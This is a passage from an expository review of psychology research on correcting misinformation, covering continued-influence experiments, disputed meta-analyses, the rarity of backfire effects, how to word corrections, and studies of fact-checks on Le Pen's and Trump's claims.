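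Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because a student who knows that the passengers were children has an answer to give, while one who knows only that they were not elderly must guess or fall back on what he read first. But people outside the laboratory are in the same position when they wonder why their water tastes bitter. The size of the advantage also depends on how well the denial works alone. When the same experimenters used a burglary story that falsely reported a stolen minivan, a specific denial reduced belief in the theft to 2.3%, leaving almost no room for a replacement to do better.

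Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to Unring the Bell*, pooled studies of many kinds of correction and found that appeals to coherence worked better than fact-checking or appeals to the credibility of a source. This suggests that people need an explanation that makes sense of what happened, but the person correcting the claim may not have one. For example, a town council can rule out poison in the water supply within a day but take weeks to find the corroded pipe behind the problem.

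### How much influence remains on average

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of the false information, but the remaining effect was small (|*r*| = 0.05, *p* = 0.045). This corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.1, and the *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.2. A random person who read a falsehood and its correction has about a 53% chance of scoring higher on belief in the falsehood than a random person who read neither. More influence therefore remained in the warehouse fire experiment than usually does.

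Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the same source as the false claim. They worked less well if the false claim came from a credible source, if people had met it several times before the correction, or if time had passed before the correction arrived. A successful propaganda campaign would tend to produce all three unfavourable conditions.

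Chan and Albarracín (2023) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a meta-analysis of science-related misinformation, on topics such as vaccines and climate change. In the corrected version of the paper, which covers 75 studies and 245 effects, they report that attempts to debunk such claims were on average unsuccessful, with a standardised effect of 0.11 (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reproduced the main results from the original data and code, although some of their further checks gave different results. Researchers have mainly disagreed about how to interpret the average.

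Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, and Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, point out that it combines two different quantities. Some of the effects measure how much belief the correction removed. Others measure how much belief remained above the level of people who never saw the claim, and Chan and Albarracín gave these a minus sign before averaging. Suppose that a rumour raises belief by an amount *M* and a correction removes a share *s* of the rise. With one effect of each kind, the average is

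(*sM* − (1 − *s*)*M*) / 2 = *M*(*s* − ½).

This average is zero when the correction removes exactly half the damage. In the invented reservoir experiment, where the denial removed three quarters, *M* is 2.0 points or 1.6 standard deviations, but the average is only 0.4. A denial that removed 40% would have a negative score. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) describes a negative score as a backfire, but the score can be negative even when people believe the rumour much less than they did before the denial.

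When Simmons separated the two kinds of effect, he found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48 and that 0.39 remained. Chan and Albarracín, using a different statistical model, estimated the reduction at 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. By either estimate, corrections removed roughly half of the misinformation's effect. This fraction is very rough because only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, so the two averages come largely from different studies. Simmons warns against citing either average as a general result.

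Chan and Albarracín defend the combined measure by arguing that debunking a claim means showing it to be false, which requires more than reducing belief in it. They also found signs of publication bias in both sets of studies. Researchers who study correction seem to leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence seem to leave out cases where little persisted. Combining the effects partly cancels the two biases. This is a reasonable argument for using the measure to compare kinds of correction, the stated purpose of the meta-analysis, but an average near zero still does not mean that corrections fail. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 papers had cited the result as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same papers and counted six.

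Their comparisons between studies are probably more useful than the average. Detailed corrections worked better than simple denials, and corrections worked less well on politically polarised topics. The reduction of 0.39 is much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 that Chan and other colleagues found in 2017 for corrections in general. Many of those earlier experiments used invented events that nobody had an opinion about beforehand. Walter and Murphy likewise found that real misinformation was harder to correct than misinformation made up for an experiment.

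### Whether repeating the correction helps

Repeating a correction does help if people have heard the falsehood several times. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011) showed this in *Correcting false information in memory*, using another version of the warehouse fire story. Participants read about the flammable materials once or three times, then read no retraction, one retraction or three. A seventh group never read the falsehood. The retractions said the closet had been empty but gave no other cause for the fire. Ten minutes later, after an unrelated task, the participants answered questions about the fire.

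As Berk Özler describes in the World Bank's *Misinformation and its consequences*, people who had read the falsehood three times referred to it more than people who had read it once. Three retractions worked substantially better than one for people who had read it three times, but no better for those who had read it once. In every case, people who had read the falsehood still referred to it much more often than people who had never read it. A fact-checker who repeats a retraction can therefore expect to undo the extra damage from a repeated falsehood, but some influence will probably remain.

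Ecker and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people answer from a random sample of what they remember. To simplify, suppose someone's memory contains three records of the falsehood and one of the retraction, and he draws two of the four at random. He misses the retraction half the time. With three records of each, he misses it one time in five. If he has only one record of the falsehood, he is already unlikely to miss a single retraction, so more retractions add little.

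In a second experiment, some participants had to memorise a seven-digit number while they read. Among people who had read the falsehood with full attention, a retraction had a significant effect only if they also read the retraction with full attention. This matters for corrections that people see while scrolling through a feed or hear on the radio at work. Repeating a correction might help distracted people by giving them another chance to notice it, but the experiment did not test this.

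Neither experiment suggests that extra retractions reinforce the claim. In the first, three retractions worked at least as well as one, even though each reminded people of the closet. But ten minutes is too short to reveal an effect that might appear only after people forget the retractions.

### Before, during or after reading

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, tested the timing of corrections over a longer period. Across two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it, while a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

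Tags shown after the headlines reduced mistakes by 25.3% compared with the control group, while tags shown alongside reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headlines increased mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. These percentages include mistakes about true headlines, where the late tags had their clearest advantage. For false headlines alone, tags shown after lowered the average rating by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Tags shown before had no reliable effect on belief in false headlines.

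Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag shown after a headline works as feedback. Someone who has just judged the headline to be accurate is surprised to learn that it is false, and the surprise helps her remember. She might pay less attention to a headline she already knows is false, and so fail to store the headline and the tag together in memory. If this is right, the advantage of tagging afterward may be smaller on social media, where people often scroll past a headline without judging it.

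False claims may persist because people store both the claim and its correction and later forget the correction. This explanation fits the finding that tags worked better after a claim than before it. If people resisted corrections because they did not want to change a belief, tags should work best beforehand, when people have no belief to change. Swire-Thompson (2022) also cites an experiment by Wahlheim, Alexander and Peske in which people believed false claims less when they remembered the corrections.

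"After" in these experiments means within seconds, so the results don't show that a newspaper should wait before correcting a story. Walter and Tukachinsky found that delay made corrections less effective. A tag before a headline is also quite different from a fuller warning. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) told some participants at the outset how retracted information can keep affecting people's reasoning. These participants relied on the retracted information less than others did, but still to some extent.

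### After two weeks and longer

Most experiments with the warehouse fire end within an hour. To see how long the effects of ordinary fact-checks last, Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, worked with fact-checking organisations in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom to run simultaneous experiments. In September and October 2020, they tested 22 fact-checks, randomly assigning who saw them. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries, with little variation between them. Porter and Wood could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later, though these may have become much smaller.

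Carey and colleagues (2022), in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, found a much less durable effect. They showed fact-checks to people in the United States, Great Britain and Canada, and asked about four false claims, including that the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon and that a group funded by Bill Gates had patented it. Belief in the claims fell immediately in all three countries. In the United States and Great Britain, where the researchers surveyed the same people again, the improvement was no longer measurable weeks later, even when people had seen more than one fact-check.

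The two studies are compatible if effects typically last a couple of weeks and then fade, but other differences may matter more. People could hardly avoid the subject of COVID-19 during the pandemic, and many probably came across the false claims again between surveys. The experimenters did not control what else people read in those weeks, and that reading may have counteracted the fact-checks.

Carey and colleagues observed belief regression. People who had seen the fact-checks ended up with about the same beliefs as people who had not, with no sign that they believed the claims more. On the familiarity account, a backfire should appear at this point. But many people must have known these claims already, so one more exposure would have added little familiarity. The result is reassuring about correcting well-known rumours, but it is weaker evidence about obscure ones.

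### When people distrust the corrector

The participants may be reasonable to keep some belief in a claim after it is corrected, but how much depends on how far they trust the source of the correction. As the earlier calculation showed, a resident who gives the town council only a 60% chance of being honest should keep some belief in the rumour after the council denies it. If she gives the rumour a 50% chance of being true before the denial, and the council a chance *h* of being honest, her belief afterwards should be (1 − *h*)/(2 − *h*). When *h* is 75%, this equals 20%, her belief before she heard the rumour. If she trusts the council more than that, the denial should leave her less inclined to believe the rumour than if she had never heard it.

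In a preregistered experiment, *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that people believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest. The advantage Walter and Tukachinsky found for corrections from the original source is consistent with this, since someone who withdraws his own claim has little reason to lie about it. Lande-Brenner, Ecker and Mayo (2026), in *When scientific sources fail to convince*, simulated a WhatsApp conversation about COVID-19 vaccines. A correction that cited scientific sources had no effect on vaccine sceptics in 2024, and in an earlier experiment during the pandemic it had even raised their belief in the claim it corrected. A citation to scientists is weak evidence to people who doubt them. Prompting people to think about evidence made such corrections more effective, which suggests that distrust was not the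 only obstacle.

Distrust does not explain everything. Other experimenters designed retractions to be highly credible, and participants rated them as credible. People who believed the retraction less relied on the falsehood more, as the defence predicts, but the falsehood still had substantial influence. The minibus experiment is also hard to explain by distrust alone. The same police force issued both the bare denial and the denial that mentioned schoolchildren, yet 38.1% of students still answered "elderly" after the first and 6.7% after the second. A detailed statement may seem more trustworthy than a brief one, but the difference in trust would have to be enormous to account for the gap.

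In the COVID-19 experiments, fact-checks worked best among people who were more vulnerable to the false claims, including those with little trust in health institutions, according to Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, in Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters*. If distrust were the main reason that corrections fall short, people with little trust should have changed their minds least. The more vulnerable people probably believed the claims more to begin with, which left more room for their beliefs to change, but they did not dismiss the fact-checks, at least on the day they read them.

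## Experiments on corrections that repeat the falsehood

In the warehouse fire experiments, repeating a retraction did no harm, at least ten minutes later. The advice to avoid repeating a myth came from other studies, in which people seemed to believe a false claim more after reading that it was false. These studies were few, but they became well known long before anyone repeated them on a larger scale.

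### The evidence behind the warning

Skurnik, Yoon, Park and Schwarz (2005), in *How Warnings About False Claims Become Recommendations*, told people once that some claims were false and several times that others were. Three days later, older adults were more likely to misremember a claim as true if they had heard several times that it was false, as would be expected if familiarity with a claim outlasts memory of the warning. Younger adults did not show the pattern, and neither did older adults after a shorter delay. Ecker and colleagues point out that the study had no baseline. It compared several warnings with one, so we cannot tell from it whether warnings left people believing the claims more than if they had never come across them.

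According to Ecker and colleagues, the only clear demonstration of familiarity backfire was in a manuscript that Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz never published. They gave people a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, readers misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts and had a more negative attitude to the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. Most researchers know of the experiment through a 2007 review by Schwarz and colleagues. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) notes that the manuscript is not available even as a preprint, so others cannot check how the experimenters scored or analysed the answers.

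The standard example of worldview backfire comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In 2005, Nyhan and Reifler tried to correct a false belief about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and conservatives who read the correction came to hold the belief more strongly. *Processing political misinformation* reports that when they tried again in 2006, the correction reduced conservatives' belief. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war, but a chance result in 2005 would explain the difference equally well.

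Cook and Lewandowsky drew on this research in *The Debunking Handbook* (2011), a short guide for people who correct misinformation. It warned of both kinds of backfire and advised readers to avoid repeating a myth as far as possible. A town council following this advice would talk about its corroded pipe and say nothing about refugees or poison. Residents who had heard the rumour might not realise the council was answering it.

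### Myths that people already know

Cameron and colleagues (2013) tested the advice directly with several leaflets about the flu vaccine, including the original flyer. Some leaflets repeated the myths and one gave only the facts. They measured people's knowledge before they read a leaflet and again a week later. Ecker and colleagues report that every leaflet reduced misconceptions. The myths-and-facts format worked best, and the facts-only leaflet, which followed the Handbook's advice, worked worst.

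Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) made conditions as favourable to backfire as they could. They corrected real myths with brief or detailed explanations and presented each myth three times, which should have made it quite familiar. They tested younger and older adults after delays ranging from a few minutes to three weeks. Familiarity backfire should have appeared among older adults who had read a brief correction three weeks earlier, but they still believed the myths less than before the correction, as did every other group. The benefit shrank with time, so the experiment supports continued influence but not backfire.

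Some of the best evidence that corrections can reinforce myths comes from Pluviano and colleagues (2017), who gave people ten myths about vaccines, each paired with a fact. A week later, they were more worried about side effects than a control group, believed more strongly that vaccines cause autism, and were less willing to vaccinate. The study had only 120 participants in four groups, but a follow-up with 60 parents produced similar results on side effects and autism.

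Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated the experiment with 380 adults in the United Kingdom. They measured each outcome with seven questions instead of one, which makes the scores less noisy. They also added a group that read the ten myths labelled as myths, without the facts. This group should have been the most likely to show familiarity backfire, because a label alone gives people little to remember except the myth.

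No group ended up with significantly stronger misconceptions than the control group, either immediately or after a week. Myths paired with facts immediately reduced worry about side effects and belief in a link between vaccines and autism. The differences were smaller a week later and no longer significant once the experimenters allowed for the number of comparisons. Myths presented without facts had no reliable effect. There was also no backfire among the 110 parents of young children or the third of participants who were most hostile to vaccines.

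With about 76 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small backfire, but Pluviano and colleagues reported fairly large effects. The successful correction changed what people believed about vaccines, but none of the materials changed how willing people were to vaccinate.

Five studies of false claims about companies, with 4,337 participants in total, also found no familiarity backfire, since none showed repetition adding more belief than the correction removed. Repetition reliably increased belief in the claims, but corrections typically cancelled the increase, and strong, unambiguous labels outweighed it.

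### Claims that people have never heard

Ecker and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,718 American adults to test a harder case, in which the correction addresses a claim that the audience has never heard. The rumour is similarly new to the residents in the last row of the reservoir table. The researchers asked a separate group how familiar 48 claims were, and kept six true and six false ones that hardly anyone knew. One of the true claims was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn.

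People in the correction-alone groups saw each claim only in a post by a fictional fact-checker, with the word "TRUE" or "FALSE" beside it. The posts gave no explanation, because an explanation would have made the correction easier to remember. A week later, participants rated statements that would follow from the claims, then the claims themselves, both from 0 to 10. The inference questions came first because asking people whether they believe a claim means repeating it. Another group answered the same questions without seeing any of the posts. The table gives the average scores for the false claims.

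| Experiment | Measure | No exposure | Correction alone, a week earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Inferences | 5.06 | 5.40 | +0.34 |
| First | Belief | 4.38 | 4.39 | +0.01 |
| Second | Inferences | 5.01 | 4.99 | −0.02 |
| Second | Belief | 4.29 | 3.99 | −0.30 |
| Third, easy memory task | Inferences | 5.11 | 4.74 | −0.37 |
| Third, easy memory task | Belief | 4.52 | 4.02 | −0.50 |
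| Third, hard memory task | Inferences | 5.11 | 5.08 | −0.03 |
| Third, hard memory task | Belief | 4.52 | 4.16 | −0.36 |

The first experiment found a small familiarity backfire in people's inferences but not in their stated beliefs. Its groups were too small because the experimenters had mistakenly used a sample size calculated for two groups when there were four. The second experiment repeated the conditions with more people in each, and the backfire disappeared.

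In the third experiment, participants had to remember a pattern of dots while reading each correction. Ecker and colleagues expected hard patterns to interfere with memory for the correction and so make a backfire more likely. The correction reduced both measures of belief when the pattern was easy but had no reliable effect when it was hard. Distraction therefore made the correction less effective but did not make it backfire.

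Across the three experiments combined, the data on inferences were about nine times more likely if the correction had no effect than if it had one. Based on the standard errors, the combined experiments could have missed a backfire of up to about 0.1 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, with the easy memory task, and about twice that with the hard task. In the reservoir example, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation would be 0.125 points. The council's denial would still lower average belief if more than about one resident in thirteen had already heard the rumour. One weakness is that the experimenters recruited the no-exposure groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random.

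The effect of a bare correction also wore off quickly in these experiments. In the second one, people who saw only the correction had an average inference score of 3.65 when tested straight away, far below the no-exposure group's 5.01. A week later, the average was 4.99. The word "TRUE" had a more lasting effect on stated belief. It raised average belief in the true claims from 3.77 to 5.56 straight away, and the average was still 5.71 after a week. Inferences from the true claims weakened, however.

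Ecker and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, which supports a true claim but works against the correction of a false one. So the theory behind familiarity backfire may be partly right. Familiarity seems to increase belief again as people forget the correction, but in these experiments belief only returned to where it would have been anyway.

### Statements marked as false

Many experiments on the illusory truth effect include a similar comparison. Participants first see some statements with a veracity cue, meaning any sign that a statement is true or false. Later they rate the truth of these statements and of new ones. If familiarity backfire occurred, participants would rate statements they had seen marked as false as truer than new statements.

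Ye and colleagues found that, on average, repetition reduced belief in statements marked as false, with an effect of −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.33 to −0.03) across 40 results. The effect was 0.43 for unmarked statements and 0.70 for those marked as true. These averages don't adjust for other differences between the studies, so they don't isolate the effect of marking a statement as true or false.

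The average for false cues also combines very different methods. Ye, Attali and colleagues break it down in their *Supplementary Information*:

| How participants learned that a statement was false | Results | Effect of repetition (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after the whole list, or just before the final ratings | 7 | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 |
| Feedback straight after judging each statement | 2 | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 |
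| A source known to be unreliable | 16 | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | 10 | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 |
| A label on the statement | 5 | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 |

The main article gives larger figures, such as −1.12 for delayed feedback, because it reports differences from statements with no cue.

Feedback worked best, which fits the finding by Brashier and colleagues that tags help more after a headline than before it. But some participants received the delayed feedback at the start of the final test, so they had little time to forget it. Its advantage might be smaller a week later.

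Labels had the weakest result. If the estimate of 0.27 is right, seeing a labelled falsehood somewhat increases belief in it, which would be a familiarity backfire. But the estimate is based on only five results, and its interval includes zero. The wording of a label probably matters. Ye and colleagues mention earlier work in which a notice that fact-checkers disputed a claim made little difference, while the plain word "false" eliminated the effect of repetition. The experiments with obscure claims are better evidence on explicit labels because they were designed to detect a backfire and tested people after a week.

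Corrections rarely increase belief, perhaps partly because they make people think about whether a claim is true. In the same meta-analysis, repetition had an effect of 0.10 when participants judged the truth of statements on first seeing them, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* that a correction might work in a similar way. A reader who first meets the reservoir rumour in the council's denial has a reason to ask whether it is true, while someone who overhears it on a bus may not stop to ask.

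### Denials that come out of the blue

Unlike a "FALSE" tag, which makes it clear that somebody has made the claim, a sentence such as "the car was not blue" can deny something nobody has said. Autry and Duarte (2021) argued that such a denial takes more effort to understand, which could make the denied idea more familiar. In their first experiment, people who read a long story containing a denial of this kind later relied on the denied detail more than readers who had seen neither the detail nor the denial.

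This is a backfire in the strict sense, but the result came from a single story. In a second experiment with a wider range of stories, the effect was not statistically significant. Prike and colleagues also suspect that the denials were odd. Readers expect writers to mention things for a reason. If a story says that a table was not square when nobody had suggested it was, a reader may conclude that there was some reason to think it was square.

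To avoid this problem, Prike and colleagues used denials of claims that mattered to the story. In one report, a football club has left its star player out of an important match, and the chairman says this is not because of a failed drug test. Only some participants had already read that the player had failed a test.

In the first experiment, 276 people answered open questions about four such reports. Those who had read only the denial were not reliably more likely to mention the false cause than people who had read neither the claim nor the denial. The second experiment, with 604 people, used rating scales, which pick up weaker beliefs. The denial alone reduced reliance on the false cause by 0.48 standard deviations when participants answered immediately. After a week the reduction was only 0.04, and the data were about twelve times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.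 As with the obscure claims, the denial had stopped helping but there was no sign of harm.

The third experiment tested whether distrust could cause a backfire. Prike and colleagues picked two reports whose denials people found believable, about a house fire and a car crash, and two whose denials they doubted. One of the denials people doubted was about the footballer. In the other, a city spokesperson said building a sports arena had not caused the city's budget deficit. Another 276 people read the reports, and none saw the false claim stated as fact.

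On the rating scales, the believable denials reduced reliance on the false cause by 0.47 standard deviations, and the doubtful ones had no effect. But in the open answers, the doubtful denials made people mention the false cause more often. One participant reasoned that the arena was probably to blame because officials had said it wasn't.

Open answers may exaggerate this kind of effect. Hardly anyone mentions a failed drug test unless something has suggested it, so mentions can only go up. The believable and doubtful denials also came from different stories, which may have differed in other ways. Still, as Prike and colleagues point out, it may be rational to believe a claim more after a self-serving source denies it. A council worried about this should have someone with no stake in the matter, such as an independent laboratory, report on the water.

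### Corrections that go against people's politics

Wood and Porter (2019) ran the largest test of worldview backfire in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none of the corrections backfired, according to the blog The Logic of Science in *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026). They chose politically divisive issues, on which the theory predicts that people will defend their side. If the corrections had done nothing, chance alone should have produced about one statistically significant backfire among 52 tests, so finding none suggests that most of them worked at least a little.

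Flynn and Li's summary, *The elusive backfire effect*, reports that people were more likely to use the new information to update their beliefs than to argue against it. Arguing takes effort, and most people may not care enough about a particular fact to bother. Corrections could still backfire among the few who do care, and an average might hide this. The vaccine experiment looked for this by weighting people's attitudes to vaccines by how important those attitudes were to their identity. It found no backfire even among the most extreme tenth of participants, but that group was very small, so the result doesn't settle the question.

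Nyhan has also changed how he describes the effect. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), he argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general the original finding was. He describes an emerging consensus that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact had already reviewed the research in 2019 and concluded that backfire effects are rare (Sippitt, 2019, *Our "backfire effect" research review*).

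### Noise that looks like backfire

Unreliable survey questions may explain why so many backfires appear in one experiment and vanish in the next. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by *δ* standard deviations, and that answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at *r*. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the share of people whose second answer is higher than their first is

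Φ(−*δ* / √(2(1 − *r*))),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For a correction that lowers belief by half a standard deviation, the share is 18% when *r* is 0.85 and 32% when *r* is 0.40. With the noisier question, almost a third of people seem to have backfired.

Real answers showed the same pattern when Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues tested 21 false claims: the less consistently people rated a claim from one occasion to the next, the more often belief in it seemed to backfire. No claim backfired more among people who had read a correction than among those who had only answered the questions twice. How important a claim was to people did not predict whether it backfired, although worldview backfire should be most common for claims that matter to them.

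The vaccine experiment shows how easily noise could mislead a researcher. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson counted the people who were more concerned about vaccines after reading the materials than before. Among those who read myths paired with facts, the share was 5% on the day and 12% a week later. In the control group, which read unrelated healthcare advice, it was 20% on the day and 10% a week later. Without the control group, a researcher might have reported that the correction backfired for 12% of readers.

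### When people forget that a headline was corrected

Corrections could still harm people who forget them, even if the average result shows no harm. With this concern in mind, Wahlheim and colleagues compared corrections showing only the false detail, only the true detail, or both. The false headlines came from fact-checking websites. One said that gasoline prices had risen 25% in the first half of 2018, when they had risen 15%. Participants rated each headline from 1 to 4 before the correction, a few minutes after it, and again after a week (351 people) or a month (another 369).

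All three formats reduced belief immediately, but the two that repeated the falsehood reduced it more than the one that gave only the truth, by at least 0.40 standard deviations. Showing both the falsehood and the truth worked best after a week and after a month. Showing only the truth worked worst after a week, but after a month the other two formats were about equal. In every format, belief in corrected headlines remained lower than belief in uncorrected false headlines.

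These results are the opposite of what the Handbook's advice would predict. They favour the integration accounts, which hold that people remember a correction better if they store it together with the claim. Participants were most likely to remember that a headline had been corrected when they had seen both details. But each detail stayed on the screen for eight seconds, so they also spent twice as long on those corrections, and some of the advantage may come from the extra time.

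The less reassuring results concern headlines that people did not recognise as corrected. Wahlheim and colleagues counted a correction as recognised only if the participant was certain of it. When people recognised a correction at both tests, their belief stayed well below its original level. When they recognised it at neither test, belief sometimes ended up higher than before the correction:

- After corrections that gave only the truth, belief was above its original level at both tests, including the one a few minutes later.
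- After corrections that showed only the falsehood, it was above its original level after a month, though only just significantly, and not after a week.
- After corrections that showed both, it was not reliably above its original level at any point.

The rise was most consistent in the format that did not repeat the false detail, so repeating it can't be the main cause. Wahlheim and colleagues suggest that some people mistook the truth-only corrections for confirmations, which looked much the same. Someone who remembers a "true" label on a post about rising gasoline prices may well think the post confirmed the headline.

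It is also unclear whether forgetting the correction caused the higher belief. Participants who found a headline convincing may have assumed for that reason that nobody had corrected it. The experimenters could not randomly decide who would forget, so this analysis cannot separate the two explanations, but it does identify a group that future experiments should examine. For now, the evidence that corrections do harm is weaker than the evidence that they help on average, and repeating the falsehood next to the truth seems the least risky format.

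### How to word a correction

The evidence supports stating the false claim once, clearly marked as false, next to the true account. In an experiment by Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017), corrections that restated the false information in full reduced its influence more than corrections that restated only part of it or none. They concluded that the old advice to avoid all repetition, given in the Handbook that Lewandowsky co-wrote, was "unwarranted". They still recommend against unnecessary repetition, because further mentions could make the claim more familiar without making the correction clearer.

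The council could reasonably say, "A corroded pipe is making the water taste bitter. Some people have heard that refugees poisoned the reservoir. That is false. Our tests found metal from the pipe and no poison. We are replacing the pipe this week." This statement mentions the rumour once, says plainly that it is false and gives residents another explanation for the taste.

This statement has the form of a "truth sandwich", an idea associated with the linguist George Lakoff. The writer begins with the truth, mentions the falsehood and then returns to the truth. The order seems to matter less than the contents. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections that began with the myth and corrections that began with the fact. Wahlheim and colleagues had the most success with a format that put the falsehood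 first, but they did not test the opposite order. Starting with the truth has a practical advantage, since many people read only the headline or the first sentence.

*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, the second edition of the Handbook, dropped the warning against repeating the myth. It recommends stating the fact, warning readers that a myth is coming, mentioning the myth once, explaining why it is misleading, and restating the fact. It also advises against withholding corrections for fear of a backfire. Its 22 authors included Reifler, whose work with Nyhan had made worldview backfire famous, as well as Wood and Porter.

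There can still be good reasons to leave an obscure claim alone. Prike and colleagues mention that a correction can draw attention to the source of a falsehood or adopt the falsehood's framing of an issue. Ecker and colleagues give the example of an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax". This may weaken people's belief that a tax is coming, but the word "tax" may also lead those who dislike taxes to see climate change as a threat to their finances. Ecker and colleagues suspect that repeating a frame could do more damage than repeating the false claim, but their experiments measured only belief in the claims.

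## Political and reputational claims after correction

After a correction, a resident can stop believing that refugees poisoned the reservoir and still want them gone. To test whether a claim's core message still influences people after a correction, an experiment has to measure attitudes as well as belief in the claim.

### Marine Le Pen's figures on immigration

In *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020) measured both. In March 2017, a month before the first round of the French presidential election, they surveyed 2,480 adults in five regions where the far-right National Front had done well. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group read statements about immigration by the party's candidate, Marine Le Pen. Another read official figures on the same subjects, a third read the statements followed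 by the figures, and a control group read nothing.

Le Pen argued that refugees came to France for money rather than safety. She said that 99% of the migrants in pictures she had seen were men, and that men fleeing persecution would not leave their families behind. According to the United Nations refugee agency, 58% of those who crossed the Mediterranean in 2015 were men. She also said that only 5% of foreigners arriving in France had a work contract, so the nation was taking care of the other 95%. The national statistics institute's figures showed that about 45% of immigrants worked, compared with 51% of the rest of the population. She contrasted refugees with the French who fought the Germans in the Second World War, but according to the official text, a quarter of the French population had fled south in 1940.

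The table shows the control group's answers and how many percentage points the other groups differed by. The differences are adjusted for how people voted in 2012, among other things.

| Answer | Control group | Statements | Statements, then figures | Figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the share of men among refugees | 15.7% | −2.3 | +31.2 | +44.4 |
| Thinks refugees come for economic reasons | 32.2% | +12.7 | +6.7 | +1.7 |
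| Agrees with Le Pen on immigration | 53.2% | +5.0 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| Intends to vote for Le Pen | 37.3% | +4.9 | +4.8 | +3.0 |

People who read Le Pen's statements were about five points more likely to say they would vote for her, whether or not they also read the official figures. Distrust of official sources can't explain much of this result, because the figures clearly improved people's knowledge, even when they had just read Le Pen's version. The figures also reversed about half of the rise in the belief that refugees come for economic reasons.

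The near match between 4.9 and 4.8 does not establish that adding the figures had no effect. With about 620 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 4.5 points either way, so it could have removed most of Le Pen's gain or nearly doubled it. The gain was statistically significant only after Barrera and colleagues adjusted for past votes. They also measured support indirectly, by asking people how many candidates on a list they supported but not which ones. This put Le Pen's support at 38% in the control group and 45% or 46% in the others, but the differences could be due to chance. Participants gave all these answers minutes after reading, before they had voted.

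If the figures did leave Le Pen's gain intact, one reason may be that they did not refute her argument. A reader who learns that 58% of migrants are men can still think that so many men must be coming for work. Barrera and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that voters learned something about Le Pen herself from the statements. Her father, the party's previous leader, held extreme nationalist views. Hearing her object to immigration on economic grounds may have made her seem more moderate, and correcting her numbers would not change that.

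### Support that never depended on the claim

Many voters had also made up their minds before the experiment began. In the control group, 81% of people who had voted for Le Pen in 2012 intended to vote for her, compared with 24% of everyone else. A loyal supporter who learns that one of Le Pen's figures was wrong may have other reasons to vote for her.

Research on Donald Trump's statements fits this explanation. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign. In the first, a control group read about birdwatching, while others read a news article about Trump's convention speech, which described a country overrun by crime. Some versions added that the homicide rate in 2015 was half that of 1991, according to the FBI. Some of these also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, questioning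 the statistics or suggesting that the FBI was politically biased. The second experiment, on the night of a televised debate, corrected what Trump had implied about jobs in Michigan and Ohio.

The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, even when Manafort disputed the correction. They had no measurable effect on what people thought of Trump or his opponent, Hillary Clinton. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues reached a similar result in *Processing political misinformation* (2017). According to Barrera and colleagues, Trump's supporters in that study did not change how they intended to vote after reading corrections of his claims. The study compared the same people's answers before and after the corrections, without a separate control group.

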